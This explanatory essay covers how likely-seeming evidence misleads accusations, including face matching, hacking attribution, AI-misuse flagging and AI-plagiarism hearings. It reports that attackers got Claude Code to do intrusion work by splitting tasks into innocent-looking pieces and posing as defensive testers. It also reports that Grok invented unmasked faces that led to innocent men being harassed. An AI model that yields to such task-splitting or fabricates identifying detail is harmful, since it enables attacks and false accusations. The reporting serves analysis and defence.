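A similarity score of 94% can't be interpreted until somebody measures how often videos of different people score that high. Suppose the software gives at least that score to 80% of pairs of videos showing the same person and to 5% of pairs showing different people. The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 16. If 100,000 people were equally likely to be the bomber before the comparison, the probability that a person with that score is the bomber is about 0.02%. If only one pair of different people in 10,000 scored that high, the ratio would be 8,000 and the probability would still be only about 7%. For that measurement, Blaze News would have needed videos of many other people filmed from similar angles at similar quality, and the reports of its analysis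 don't mention any.

The method also had the same flaw as a tainted lineup. Steve Baker, one of the reporters, later said that he "was just looking at two people" he had seen on video with a similar gait, according to Law&Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell*. If Kerkhoff became a suspect because she seemed to walk like the bomber, a high gait score was likely whether or not she was guilty. If half of the innocent people chosen that way would score at least 94%, the ratio falls to 1.6. The story's two other sources did not provide independent confirmation, because they agreed with the match after viewing the comparison and the software's analysis.

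Kerkhoff had an alibi independent of the gait analysis. She was at home, and had video of herself playing with her puppies at the time. The American Bar Association had cautioned in 2023 that gait analysis cannot identify a suspect and can at most support other evidence, because video quality, surroundings and temporary medical problems all affect how a person's walk looks.

FBI agents questioned Kerkhoff two days before the article appeared, searched her home and gave her a polygraph test. Blaze News' *Former Capitol Police Officer Shauni Kerkhoff files lawsuit against Blaze Media* (2026) reports that she alleges the Blaze's inquiries caused the FBI to investigate and that the outlet then cited the investigation as independent corroboration. If that is right, readers who took the FBI's interest as a second reason to suspect her were counting the gait score twice.

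Blaze Media's lawyer replies that Kerkhoff was a person of interest to the FBI and failed the polygraph before publication. That claim comes from lawyers for the man now charged, who have a reason to point to someone else. A polygraph result could at least have contradicted the match, unlike the opinions of people who had already seen it. But an innocent person may also fail a polygraph when agents have just accused them of planting bombs, so it is a poor substitute for checking the alibi.

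In December 2025 the FBI arrested Brian Cole Jr., a Virginia man, and announced that the bomber was male. Blaze News then retracted the story, citing Cole's arrest but saying that its sources stood by their information. Lawfare reports that, according to prosecutors, Cole's phone connected to nearby cell towers at the relevant times, his credit cards paid for pipe bomb materials between 2018 and 2020, and he confessed on video. If investigators found Cole by searching purchase records, the phone data could have cleared him. If they began with the phone data, the purchase records could have done so. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection is due in the week of 15 February 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *Alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber Brian Cole Jr.’s trial set for February*.

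The evidence that Kerkhoff is innocent does not depend on his conviction. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026) reports that she has returned to her campus security job at the CIA, which had placed her on leave. In April 2026 she sued Blaze Media and the two reporters for defamation, seeking damages. The company calls the suit meritless and its reporting protected speech.

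### The faces Grok invented in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Within hours, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask in stills from a bystander's video. Grok produced pictures of an unmasked man, and people shared them with the name Steve Grove.

A still of a masked agent contains no information about the nose, mouth and jaw, so an image model fills them in with plausible features. In NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, says that such tools tend to "hallucinate facial details", so a picture can be sharp but useless for identification. A suspect's resemblance to the invented part of the face has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is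 not evidence either way, because the agent's real features had no influence on that part.

The false identification harmed at least two men. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, resembled the man in the AI-generated pictures, but he told Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that he had never been to Minnesota. Strangers attacked his Facebook page, and Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other man was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, also named Steve Grove. It is unclear where the name came from, but anyone who compared the gun shop owner's photograph with Grok's picture would have seen a likeness and might have mistaken it for confirmation.

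The differences between the pictures were a warning. In some the man was smiling, and in others he had both hands on his phone. Anyone unsure whether a tool recovers faces or makes them up can test it on a masked photograph of someone whose face they know.

News organisations, including the *Star Tribune*, identified a different man as the agent. Vice President JD Vance had said that a car dragged the agent in June 2025, and the details matched a federal court filing that named an officer. The filing did not rely on anyone's appearance, and it could easily have failed to match. Federal officials had declined to confirm the name at the time.

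### "Only a lead"

Police forces and vendors answer criticism of these cases by saying a match is only a lead. Clearview told A&E that its software "generates leads" and does not make identifications or recommend arrests. Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, search results are "strictly investigative leads", and officers are to act on their own determination of identity, not solely on the result.

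This is a fair description of the software. A weak lead does little harm if investigators then properly test it. In the Fargo investigation, for example, West Fargo police had the same match to Lipps but sent no charges to prosecutors because they did not have enough evidence against anybody.

The officers in Jacksonville Beach and Fargo took further steps after the facial recognition match, so they could say they had not relied solely on the software. That does not justify the arrests, because a lineup built around the match and a detective's comparison of photographs both start from the same resemblance. Jacksonville Beach's policy does not define corroboration, so either step could qualify. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a search result and a lineup. Warnings alone have often failed to prevent wrongful arrests. In at least five of the seven known by April 2024, police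 had received explicit warnings that a match did not justify an arrest, according to an ACLU submission cited by Tom's Hardware.

Wessler compares a face match to an anonymous tip, which police would try to confirm or refute before acting. The comparison is useful, but a tip usually includes details they can check, such as a name, a car or a place, whereas a match gives them only a resemblance. Detectives therefore have to look elsewhere for facts to check.

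Approval by a prosecutor or judge is not an independent check either. In Lipps's case, both accepted that there was probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. A judge deciding on a warrant sees what the officer chose to include. If the complaint in Dillon's case is right, the application included the match and the lineup but left out the regular customer, the number-plate search and the denial. The judge's approval then depended on the same face search as everything else in the application.

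## Attributing cyberattacks and misuse of AI models

Bank records from the days of the crime cleared Angela Lipps. A government accused of a cyberattack can rarely offer similar evidence, because its hackers could have been anywhere. They may live in one country, rent servers in a second and break into networks in a third. Investigators therefore try to identify the machines that carried out the attack, the operator who controlled them, the group the operator belongs to, and the state, if any, that sponsors the group.

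### From a machine to a state

The AI company Anthropic describes a case with evidence at all four levels in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on people who used its model Claude for attacks, fraud and surveillance. The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The last row of the table draws on Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026).

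| Level | Evidence about GTG-20006 | Why the next level may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Malware, such as a Windows program called PowerChrome, and the servers that delivered it | Attackers rent or hijack machines, and this group hijacked the Wi-Fi systems of hotels |
| Operator | A Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz" | A Russian speaker may be a criminal or a volunteer |
| Group | Methods and targets that fit public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group | Groups copy each other's methods |
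| State | Western intelligence agencies' attribution of Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service | If the group is wrong, this evidence is about somebody else |

Anthropic cautiously describes the operator's methods and targets as "consistent with" Russian state espionage. This covers only half of a likelihood ratio, since a reader also needs to know how often other groups would use similar methods and choose similar targets.

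Evidence that identifies individuals may not show who directed them. Martin reports that Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Their group had found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which many people would take for the work of a state. The students' enrollment at the university does not show whether any official directed them.

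*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a US advisory from the FBI, NSA and CNMF, describes a group whose products have helped hackers hide their location. If several teams use the same concealment service, tracing an attack to one of its servers identifies the supplier but not the team responsible.

Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that a server belonged to the attackers, 90% sure that, if it did, a certain group ran it, and 85% sure that, if both are true, the group works for a state. If the accusation against the state depends on that chain alone, its probability is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 73%. Each link is at least "very likely" on the US intelligence scale, but the conclusion is only "likely". An intercepted order from an official would avoid the chain, which is one reason governments can sometimes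 make accusations that companies can't.

Analysts used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal. In its cases, a hacktivist with stolen access codes, several criminals and a state spy each used AI to run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. GTG-20006 also had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a file found last month may not match the one in use today.

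### Olympic Destroyer and the forged header

Attackers can also plant clues that point to somebody else. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the games' website and Wi-Fi. Security companies named it Olympic Destroyer and soon found clues pointing to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The company Intezer also found fragments of code that Chinese groups had used.

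The most striking match was in the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave inside a Windows program, listing the tool versions used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program. Unrelated programs almost never share a header by chance, so the match seemed to identify Lazarus as the source.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from 1998, but the code referred to a Windows library that did not exist when those tools came out. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The check worked because it did not rely on the header's match with the Lazarus program, and a genuine header would have passed it.

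Kaspersky's finding removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks, including this one. The British government announced at the same time that the GRU's hackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese. The blog Hive Security attributes the attack to the GRU's Unit 74455, also called Sandworm.

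The possibility of forgery limits how strong any clue can be. Let q be the probability that, if somebody else carried out the attack, they would plant this clue. An innocent group then faces the clue with a probability of at least q, so:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / q

If identical headers occur by chance once in a million programs and forgery is impossible, a match could raise the odds that Lazarus was responsible by a factor of up to a million. If there is a 2% chance that another attacker would copy the Lazarus header, a match can raise those odds by a factor of at most 50. If Lazarus is one of eight equally likely suspects, the probability that it was responsible is then at most 88%, however rare the header is.

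An investigator should ask how easily an attacker could have faked each clue. An attacker can change text in a program, a language setting or a header in minutes, but years of access to the same private servers are much harder to fake.

### How well software names the attacker

Some software attributes cyberattacks by comparing them with records of known groups. Weinberg (2026), in *ARCANE*, tested whether such software would do better by combining evidence from many attacks. No suitable public data existed, so Weinberg simulated eight state hacking groups with 12 campaigns each. The simulated victims' files contained hidden beacons, which report back when a thief opens the files. ARCANE turned those reports into 24 features, such as time zone, tools and use of the anonymity network Tor. It then used Bayes' rule to update the probability that each group was responsible, giving less weight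 to older campaigns.

ARCANE named the right group for 27 of 88 campaigns (30.7%). A simple baseline, which compared each campaign with every group's average profile, was right for 38 (43.2%), and random guessing would have been right for 11 (12.5%). ARCANE's extra complexity did not help in this experiment, but its gap with the baseline could be due to chance (p = 0.087), so the experiment doesn't show that the simple method is better.

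The simulated groups looked too much alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of campaigns by the same group averaged 0.848, and pairs by different groups averaged 0.802. The average profiles of the two Chinese groups had a similarity of 0.99. Giving ARCANE more past campaigns to learn from did not help.

ARCANE was at least not overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 14%, and none of its answers reached the 85% that Weinberg had set as high confidence, so an agency that waited for that level would have accused nobody.

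The groups resemble each other partly because of the profiles and features Weinberg chose, so the experiment cannot show how similar real groups are. The true attacker was always one of the eight groups. Weinberg reports that evasion made little difference, but the simulated attackers evaded detection by hiding more and changing tools. Unlike the makers of Olympic Destroyer, they did not frame a rival.

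*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model a library of 2,199 published threat reports and asks it which group carried out a new attack. Rani and Shukla tested it on 30 later reports of real incidents, after GPT-4o had extracted the technical details from each. GPT-4o was also the best of the four models they tried for attribution. Out of more than 150 known groups, it named the right one on its first guess 63.3% of the time and within two guesses 73.3% of the time.

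Those scores may overstate how often a single run of AURA would be right. Rani and Shukla ran the system three times on each report and counted it as right if any run was right, but an analyst with a new case would not know which run to believe. The published figures are compatible with a single run being right anywhere from 21% of the time, if only one run in three was right on each report that AURA "solved", to 63.3%, if all three were.

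Giving credit when either of two guesses is right also ignores the harm a wrong guess could do. An agency that acted on both names would accuse at least one innocent group in every case with a single culprit. The test is also small. The 63.3% score represents 19 of 30 reports, with a 95% interval from 46% to 78%.

AURA's answers were checked against the conclusions of the security companies that wrote the reports, so if a false flag had fooled a company, AURA would have been marked correct for making the same mistake. The extracted details also included the names of malware. One set listed Crimson RAT, which is typical of the Pakistani group APT36, so whoever wrote that report had already done much of the attribution. Qian's finding that one planted sentence could mislead language models is another reason to be cautious with reports of unknown origin. Those were 2024 models, though, and newer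 ones may do better.

AURA was better at naming countries than groups, and GPT-4o's first guess at the country was right in 86.7% of cases. It still had the right country when it mistook the Russian group APT28 for APT29, also Russian, or North Korea's Lazarus for Kimsuky, also North Korean. That could be enough for a diplomat, but a prosecutor who wants to charge named officers needs the right group. A group's home country also doesn't prove that its government ordered the attack.

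### Anthropic's "high confidence" in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was testing defences. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

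The full report, published the same day, describes each phase of the attack but gives no reason for naming China. Two Anthropic employees gave reasons later. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, spoke to a reporter for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath in December, and his testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

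| Reason given | What it supports | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers (Klein) | The group | Shared suppliers or deliberate copying |
| Technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers' location (Graham) | The group | Other customers of the same network |
| Targets matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security (Klein) | The state | Other governments want the same secrets |
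| Chinese office hours with lunch breaks, and no work on Chinese holidays (both) | The operators' location | Contractors and people in nearby countries keep similar hours |

The office hours are the easiest evidence for an outsider to weigh. Suppose 80% of Chinese state campaigns keep Chinese office hours, 10% of other campaigns do, and a quarter of all such campaigns are Chinese state work. A campaign that keeps those hours would then have a 73% chance of being Chinese state work. That is too low for a public accusation, and nobody has measured the 80-to-10 ratio behind it. The conclusion depends mostly on the infrastructure evidence, which Anthropic has not published. Klein said he could not divulge all of the evidence.

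Many security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the tools used and the computers it came from, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). The Stack quoted critics who pointed out that little in the report was verifiable, and contrasted it with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity on another suspected Chinese group, which did include indicators.

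Indicators would have let other companies compare the servers with their own records of Chinese groups, which is the most useful independent check on the claim about the group. Indicators alone would not have proved that China was responsible.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to share them with the general public. Withholding them can be reasonable, because publishing them shows attackers which servers to abandon and may reveal how the investigators found them. Private sharing lets qualified recipients check the attribution, but the public can't tell whether any of them reached the same conclusion about China.

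The choice was not inevitable. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators, as Martin notes, even though GTG-20006 is also a suspected state group.

Some experts doubted the attribution because of the attackers' choice of tool. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would be more likely to build its own system than use one whose owner could detect it, and suggested that the attackers had wanted to be seen. Graham testified that they used an American model because it was the most advanced. The later Russian case makes Graham's explanation more plausible, since Midnight Blizzard's suspected operators also accepted the risk of detection. Most of the criticism in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) is about how much of the work Claude did without people, rather than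 the attribution.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. Since then the attribution has gained more repetition than confirmation:

- In a letter to the national cyber director, the senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) cited Anthropic's report as their source.
- At the December hearing, a congressman described the campaign as an attack by the Chinese government "against our country".
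- A security trainer, Rob T. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, turned the roughly 30 global targets into 30 American ones.
- The malware catalogue Malpedia calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without qualification. Its entry, Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, also gives the campaign a length of 18 months, a figure that does not appear in Anthropic's report.

A reader who found all four might count them as separate sources, as police in Maryland could have done with the face match to Kimberlee Williams. Anthropic itself now uses a weaker phrase, describing the November campaign as "suspected state-sponsored" in its September 2026 report without explaining whether its confidence has changed.

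### Six Chinese companies and distillation

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to CyberScoop, the agencies said the distillation involved billions of tokens (fragments of text) across millions of exchanges. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

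That is far more specific than Anthropic's first report on GTG-1002. Specific claims are easier for a company to rebut and for an American developer to compare with its own logs. The public doesn't have those logs, so it still can't check who was behind the accounts.

Several companies have described this kind of activity. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024, and that Google has documented similar attempts against its Gemini models. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged earlier in 2026 that Chinese labs had used 24,000 fake accounts. If each company reached its conclusion from its own records, their reports are better evidence than one company's claim repeated many times. But the companies compete with the firms they accuse, and evidence that distillation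 is common does not show that each of the six did it.

Heavy use and disguised accounts are weak evidence on their own. An ordinary corporate customer can also use billions of tokens, and ordinary Chinese users have to disguise their location because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Better evidence would be a pattern of questions that makes sense only as training material, together with payment or network records that tie the accounts to a company.

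The accusation is less certain when made against the Chinese government. Anthropic had reported no evidence of direct government involvement. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies went further and judged that the government was likely aware. Awareness is a weaker claim than direction, and the headline blurs the two.

TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. Even if the agencies are right about who did it, distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Evidence that a company queried a model therefore does not prove that it broke a rule, just as proof that a student used AI does not prove that the course forbade it.

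### When an AI provider flags one of its users

AI companies also look for misuse by individuals, and they have so many users that even a tiny error rate can affect many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If a provider of that size wrongly flagged 0.01% of its users each week, it would flag 120,000 innocent people a week.

Suppose one user in 100,000, or 12,000 people, is planning something seriously harmful, and the system catches 80% of them. It would flag 9,600 guilty users along with the 120,000 innocent ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. For 91% to be correct, it could flag no more than about one innocent user in 1.25 million.

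Human review greatly improves precision. If reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and keep 95% of the guilty ones, 1,200 innocent and 9,120 guilty users remain flagged, and precision is 88%. That is still too low if accusing an innocent user is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one, and the reviewers would have to read about 130,000 cases a week.

If errors at that rate were random, they would affect about six million different people over a year. They are more likely to fall repeatedly on people whose honest work resembles misuse, such as a novelist who asks how a poisoning would go unnoticed or a nurse who needs to know the lethal dose of a drug.

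Security workers are the clearest example of legitimate users who can look like attackers. The GTG-1002 attackers posed as defensive testers, and Graham testified that legitimate defenders use many of the same tools. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested instantly flagging requests for help finding one's own vulnerabilities. If 500,000 defenders and 1,000 attackers made such requests, only about 0.2% of the flags would fall on attackers. Such a flag could justify an automatic review of the rest of the account, but not a ban.

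A provider may correctly detect misuse of an AI model and still blame the wrong person. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their requests came through the victim's account. Before a provider names a customer to the police, it should check whether the logins, locations and payment details fit that customer's past use.

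Providers disclose more about their procedures than about their mistakes. Graham testified that in the GTG-1002 case an automated alert led to a human investigation, after which Anthropic banned accounts, notified the targets and contacted the authorities. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it sends conversations about harming others to trained reviewers, who can ban accounts. It may refer a case to the police if the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

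Neither description says how often reviewers overturn flags or how often police referrals prove groundless. Martin notes that Anthropic's September 2026 report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects. Even a count of bans would not show how many of the banned users were innocent.

Companies arguably should not be punished for publishing the findings they have. David Agranovich, who founded the team at Meta that disrupts such threats, told Martin's readers through a social media post that companies will stop sharing these findings unless somebody encourages or requires them to. Companies would find it more uncomfortable to publish their error rates than their successes, so they would probably have to be required to do it.

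Some consequences of a flag are mild enough to justify a low threshold. When Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards flag a question, the system switches to a less capable model, so a wrongly flagged biologist may get a somewhat worse answer. Anthropic has since announced changes that it says substantially reduce these false positives. A wrong report to the police is more serious because it could lead officers to visit the biologist's home.

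## Notice, hearing and appeal for the accused

A biologist whom an AI company wrongly reports to the police could end the matter by explaining their question to someone with the power to drop the case. Universities usually promise accused students a similar chance to explain themselves. In January 2026 a New York judge found that Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, had broken that promise to a first-year student, Orion Newby.

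### Newby v Adelphi University

Newby has autism and had enrolled through Adelphi's Bridges programme, which supports students with such conditions. A programme tutor helped him with his World Civilization essay, which he submitted on 7 November 2024. The judgment, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026), gives the dates of what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2024 | The professor gives the essay a zero |
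| 20 November | The professor meets Newby and reports him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denies it in writing and sends results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which his parents say put the chance of AI writing at 0% |
| 3 December | The academic integrity officer informs Newby that the professor has found him responsible, and orders him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for classes |
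| 4 December | The professor emails Newby and encourages him to contest the finding |
| 5 December | Newby appeals to the integrity officer |
| 7 December | The integrity officer rejects the appeal |
| 18 July 2025 | Newby sues |
| 28 January 2026 | The judge annuls the finding |

The professor wrote in his email that he had expected the integrity office to study the file and reach its own decision, but "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The officer's notice attributed the finding to the professor. Each apparently thought the other had made the decision. When the officer rejected the appeal, he wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence sufficient, but he did not mention the results from the other two detectors.

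New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. Judges consider only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Justice Randy Sue Marber found against Adelphi on both counts. She held that the professor's email had so undermined the accusation that the finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also broken its code of conduct, which promises students an adviser of their choice, a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a decision based on the preponderance of the relevant information (what is more likely than not). The officer had ignored Newby's evidence and then heard the appeal against his own decision. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but the judge found nothing in the conduct code that exempted plagiarism cases. The court ordered Adelphi to expunge the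 violation from Newby's record and withdrew the penalty.

Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is reliable or whether Newby used AI, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found he had not used it. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026), citing Newsday, reported that the judge called the allegations "completely false", a phrase that does not appear in the judgment. The New York Supreme Court is a state trial court whose decisions do not bind other courts, though some reports called the ruling federal.

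The procedural part of the ruling is the stronger part. In the passages the judge quotes, the professor wrote that somebody else should have judged his accusation, but he did not withdraw it. His email is therefore better evidence that the process was bad than that the essay was honest. Another university might win a similar case if it had promised its students less or if no professor had sent such an email.

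The process a student is owed also depends on whether the university is public or private. In *Rivera v State Univ. of N.Y. at Buffalo* (Supreme Court, Erie County, 2025), which did not involve AI, a state law school dismissed a student over her grades. A committee then considered her professors' comments without showing them to her, refused to let her appear and told her that she could not appeal. The judge ordered the school to take her back, partly because a public university owes its students constitutional due process. Students at a private university depend mainly on the promises in its handbook.

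Marber also did not decide how much weight Newby's two clean results deserved, which could have been a lot. When AI writes 10% of essays, a flag from the example detector described earlier makes it 90% likely that AI wrote the essay. If two other detectors each clear 95% of human essays and 30% of AI-written ones, one clean result lowers that probability to 74% and the second lowers it to 47%, too low for the preponderance that Adelphi's code required. This assumes the detectors err independently, which is doubtful. A family can also run ten detectors and submit only the two results that helped. The officer could have dealt with both problems by asking what else the parents had tried and running the essay through a better detector himself.

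### The ombudsman's cases in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's procedures can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA). Under the OIA's *Casework note* on AI, the university must show on the balance of probability that misconduct took place, and the student does not have to disprove the charge. Four cases in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) show how it applies this rule. All but the last began with a Turnitin report.

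| Further evidence against the student | How the university handled it | Outcome of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A poor viva (oral examination) | Showed the student no evidence beforehand, relied on the viva alone and rejected the appeal without proper reasons | Upheld |
| An unconvincing viva, and help from another person | Misreported the student's answers as an admission, and did not look at drafts | Partly upheld |
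| References that did not exist | Did not explain why it rejected the student's drafts and list of correct sources | Settled |
| An admission in the viva | Considered the admission, draft notes and the student's later answers under a clear AI policy | Rejected |

In the second case, the panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms, because English was not their first language. The panel also had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for such a student. The university's finding of collusion stood, because the other person had helped more than its proofreading policy allowed. Collusion was a separate offence, and the evidence for it did not show that the student had used AI.

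The invented references in the third case were better evidence than the Turnitin score, since anyone can check them. But the student's explanation, that they had mixed up details while handling many sources, was also easy to check. A muddled reference usually refers to a real source but gives the wrong year or author, whereas a chatbot's invented reference often matches no source at all. The panel could have compared the false references with the correct ones the student supplied. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown how it weighed that evidence.

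The student who confessed complained of getting no credit for honesty. The OIA found the mark of zero proportionate, partly because the student had not declared the AI use on the submission form and had been through an earlier misconduct process that covered the rules. The worry is still fair, because if confession never reduces a penalty, guilty students have good reason to deny everything and panels lose their best evidence. In its note, the OIA calls an educational response to minor or first offences good practice, which would give students more reason to confess.

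In the three successful complaints, the universities agreed or were advised to reconsider the cases afresh. None ended with a finding that the student was innocent. The cases can show what goes wrong in a hearing but not how often, because there are few of them and, the OIA suggests, students who receive light penalties are less likely to complain.

### What a fair procedure includes

The first requirement is a written notice of what the student may have done, which rule it broke and whether the suspicion covers the whole essay or only part of it. Newby's professor accused him of using Grammarly, a writing aid that corrects spelling and can also generate text. According to the professor, Newby answered that he had used Grammarly but that AI had not fabricated the essay, and both statements could be true. A notice that identified the forbidden feature and the suspicious passages would have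 given him a specific accusation to answer.

The student also needs the evidence before any meeting, including the detector's report. In the first of the OIA's cases, the student went into the viva without it. A score alone isn't enough, so the university should add the detector's error rates and the other details listed earlier for a flagged essay. If the university doesn't have those figures, its panel doesn't know how strong the flag is and should give it little weight.

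Accused people need time to answer because the best evidence of innocence takes time to collect. Newby met his professor, faced a formal report and sent his reply on the same day. His tutor had worked with him on the essay and could have described how he wrote it. That account would have been independent of Turnitin, just as Angela Lipps's bank records were independent of the face search. The judgment mentions no attempt by Adelphi to ask the tutor. Two weeks to respond seems a reasonable minimum when the accusation is about a take-home essay.

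Before deciding, the university should ask for notes, drafts and the version history, which is the word processor's record of changes. In the OIA's second case, the university did not do this, although its own rules said it would. If the university relies on a file's metadata, such as the creation date or total editing time, it should explain what it thinks the data show, because a file can look suspicious simply because the student wrote offline and pasted the text in at the end. The university should also limit what it asks for. ACU's requests for internet search histories could expose a student's health, religion or relationships to staff who are investigating one essay.

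Someone other than the accuser should then decide the case and be free to reject the detector's score, and a third person should hear any appeal. The law firm LCW draws the lesson about appeals from Newby's case in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026). A separate decision-maker does not always favour the accused. Williams (2026) reports in *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* that the provost of Dartmouth College resigned in October 2026 after a detector flagged his writing. A faculty committee had found that he used AI to alter the writing meaningfully and was not forthcoming about it, and software could not have made the second finding.

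The decision should come with written reasons that deal with the student's main points. Without them, the student cannot tell what to contest, and the person hearing the appeal cannot tell whether the panel made a mistake. The OIA also expects a university to explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. This is useful when the standard of proof is only the balance of probability, because a panel that is 60% sure would have to defend expelling somebody on that basis.

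Penalties should wait until the appeal is over. Newby's professor gave the essay a zero three days before meeting Newby to ask about it. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused* that a University of Houston-Downtown student accused of submitting AI-generated work received an F and then overturned the decision on appeal. Waiting does the university little harm, since a zero is just as severe two months later, but an honest student who loses a scholarship or a place on the next course may never get it back. The exception is a continuing danger, such as an account that an AI company suspects of attacking a hospital. The company should suspend the account immediately and hear the customer's side soon afterwards.

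If an accusation fails, the institution has to remove it from its records and tell everyone it informed that the accusation failed. Newby's mother said that the family sued because a second finding could have led to expulsion. For some honest students, another false flag is likely. If a detector flags 9.1% of a student's honest essays, the illustrative rate used earlier for the group at highest risk, the chance of at least one more flag in the next 30 essays is 94%. For a student with a 0.1% rate, it is 3%. Among honest students, a rule that punishes second offences more harshly therefore does the most harm to those whose style the detector misreads, unless the first false finding is removed from the record.

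### Weak points in a fair procedure

A university can follow all of these steps and still find an honest student guilty, because some of the evidence used in hearings is weak.

A viva is weaker evidence the longer after the essay it is held. The student in the OIA's first case said that a long gap between the essay and the viva had affected their recall, and the OIA advises universities to take such gaps into account. Suppose that 90% of students who wrote their own essay would pass a viva a week later and 60% would pass four months later, while 30% of those who had AI write it would pass at either time. Failing the viva then multiplies the odds of guilt by 7 after a week and by 1.75 after four months. A panel that began at 50% should end at 88% after a week and 64% after four months. Both are below the 91% that Blackstone's ratio would require for a failing mark.

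A viva also tests whether a student understands the essay, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it. A student who cheated can study an AI-written essay the night before, and an honest student with autism or severe anxiety may explain their own work badly. Asking how the student did the work helps, because someone who did the reading can usually say which source was hard to find or what they cut. The university should record the whole conversation, because in the OIA's second case only the transcript revealed the panel's mistake.

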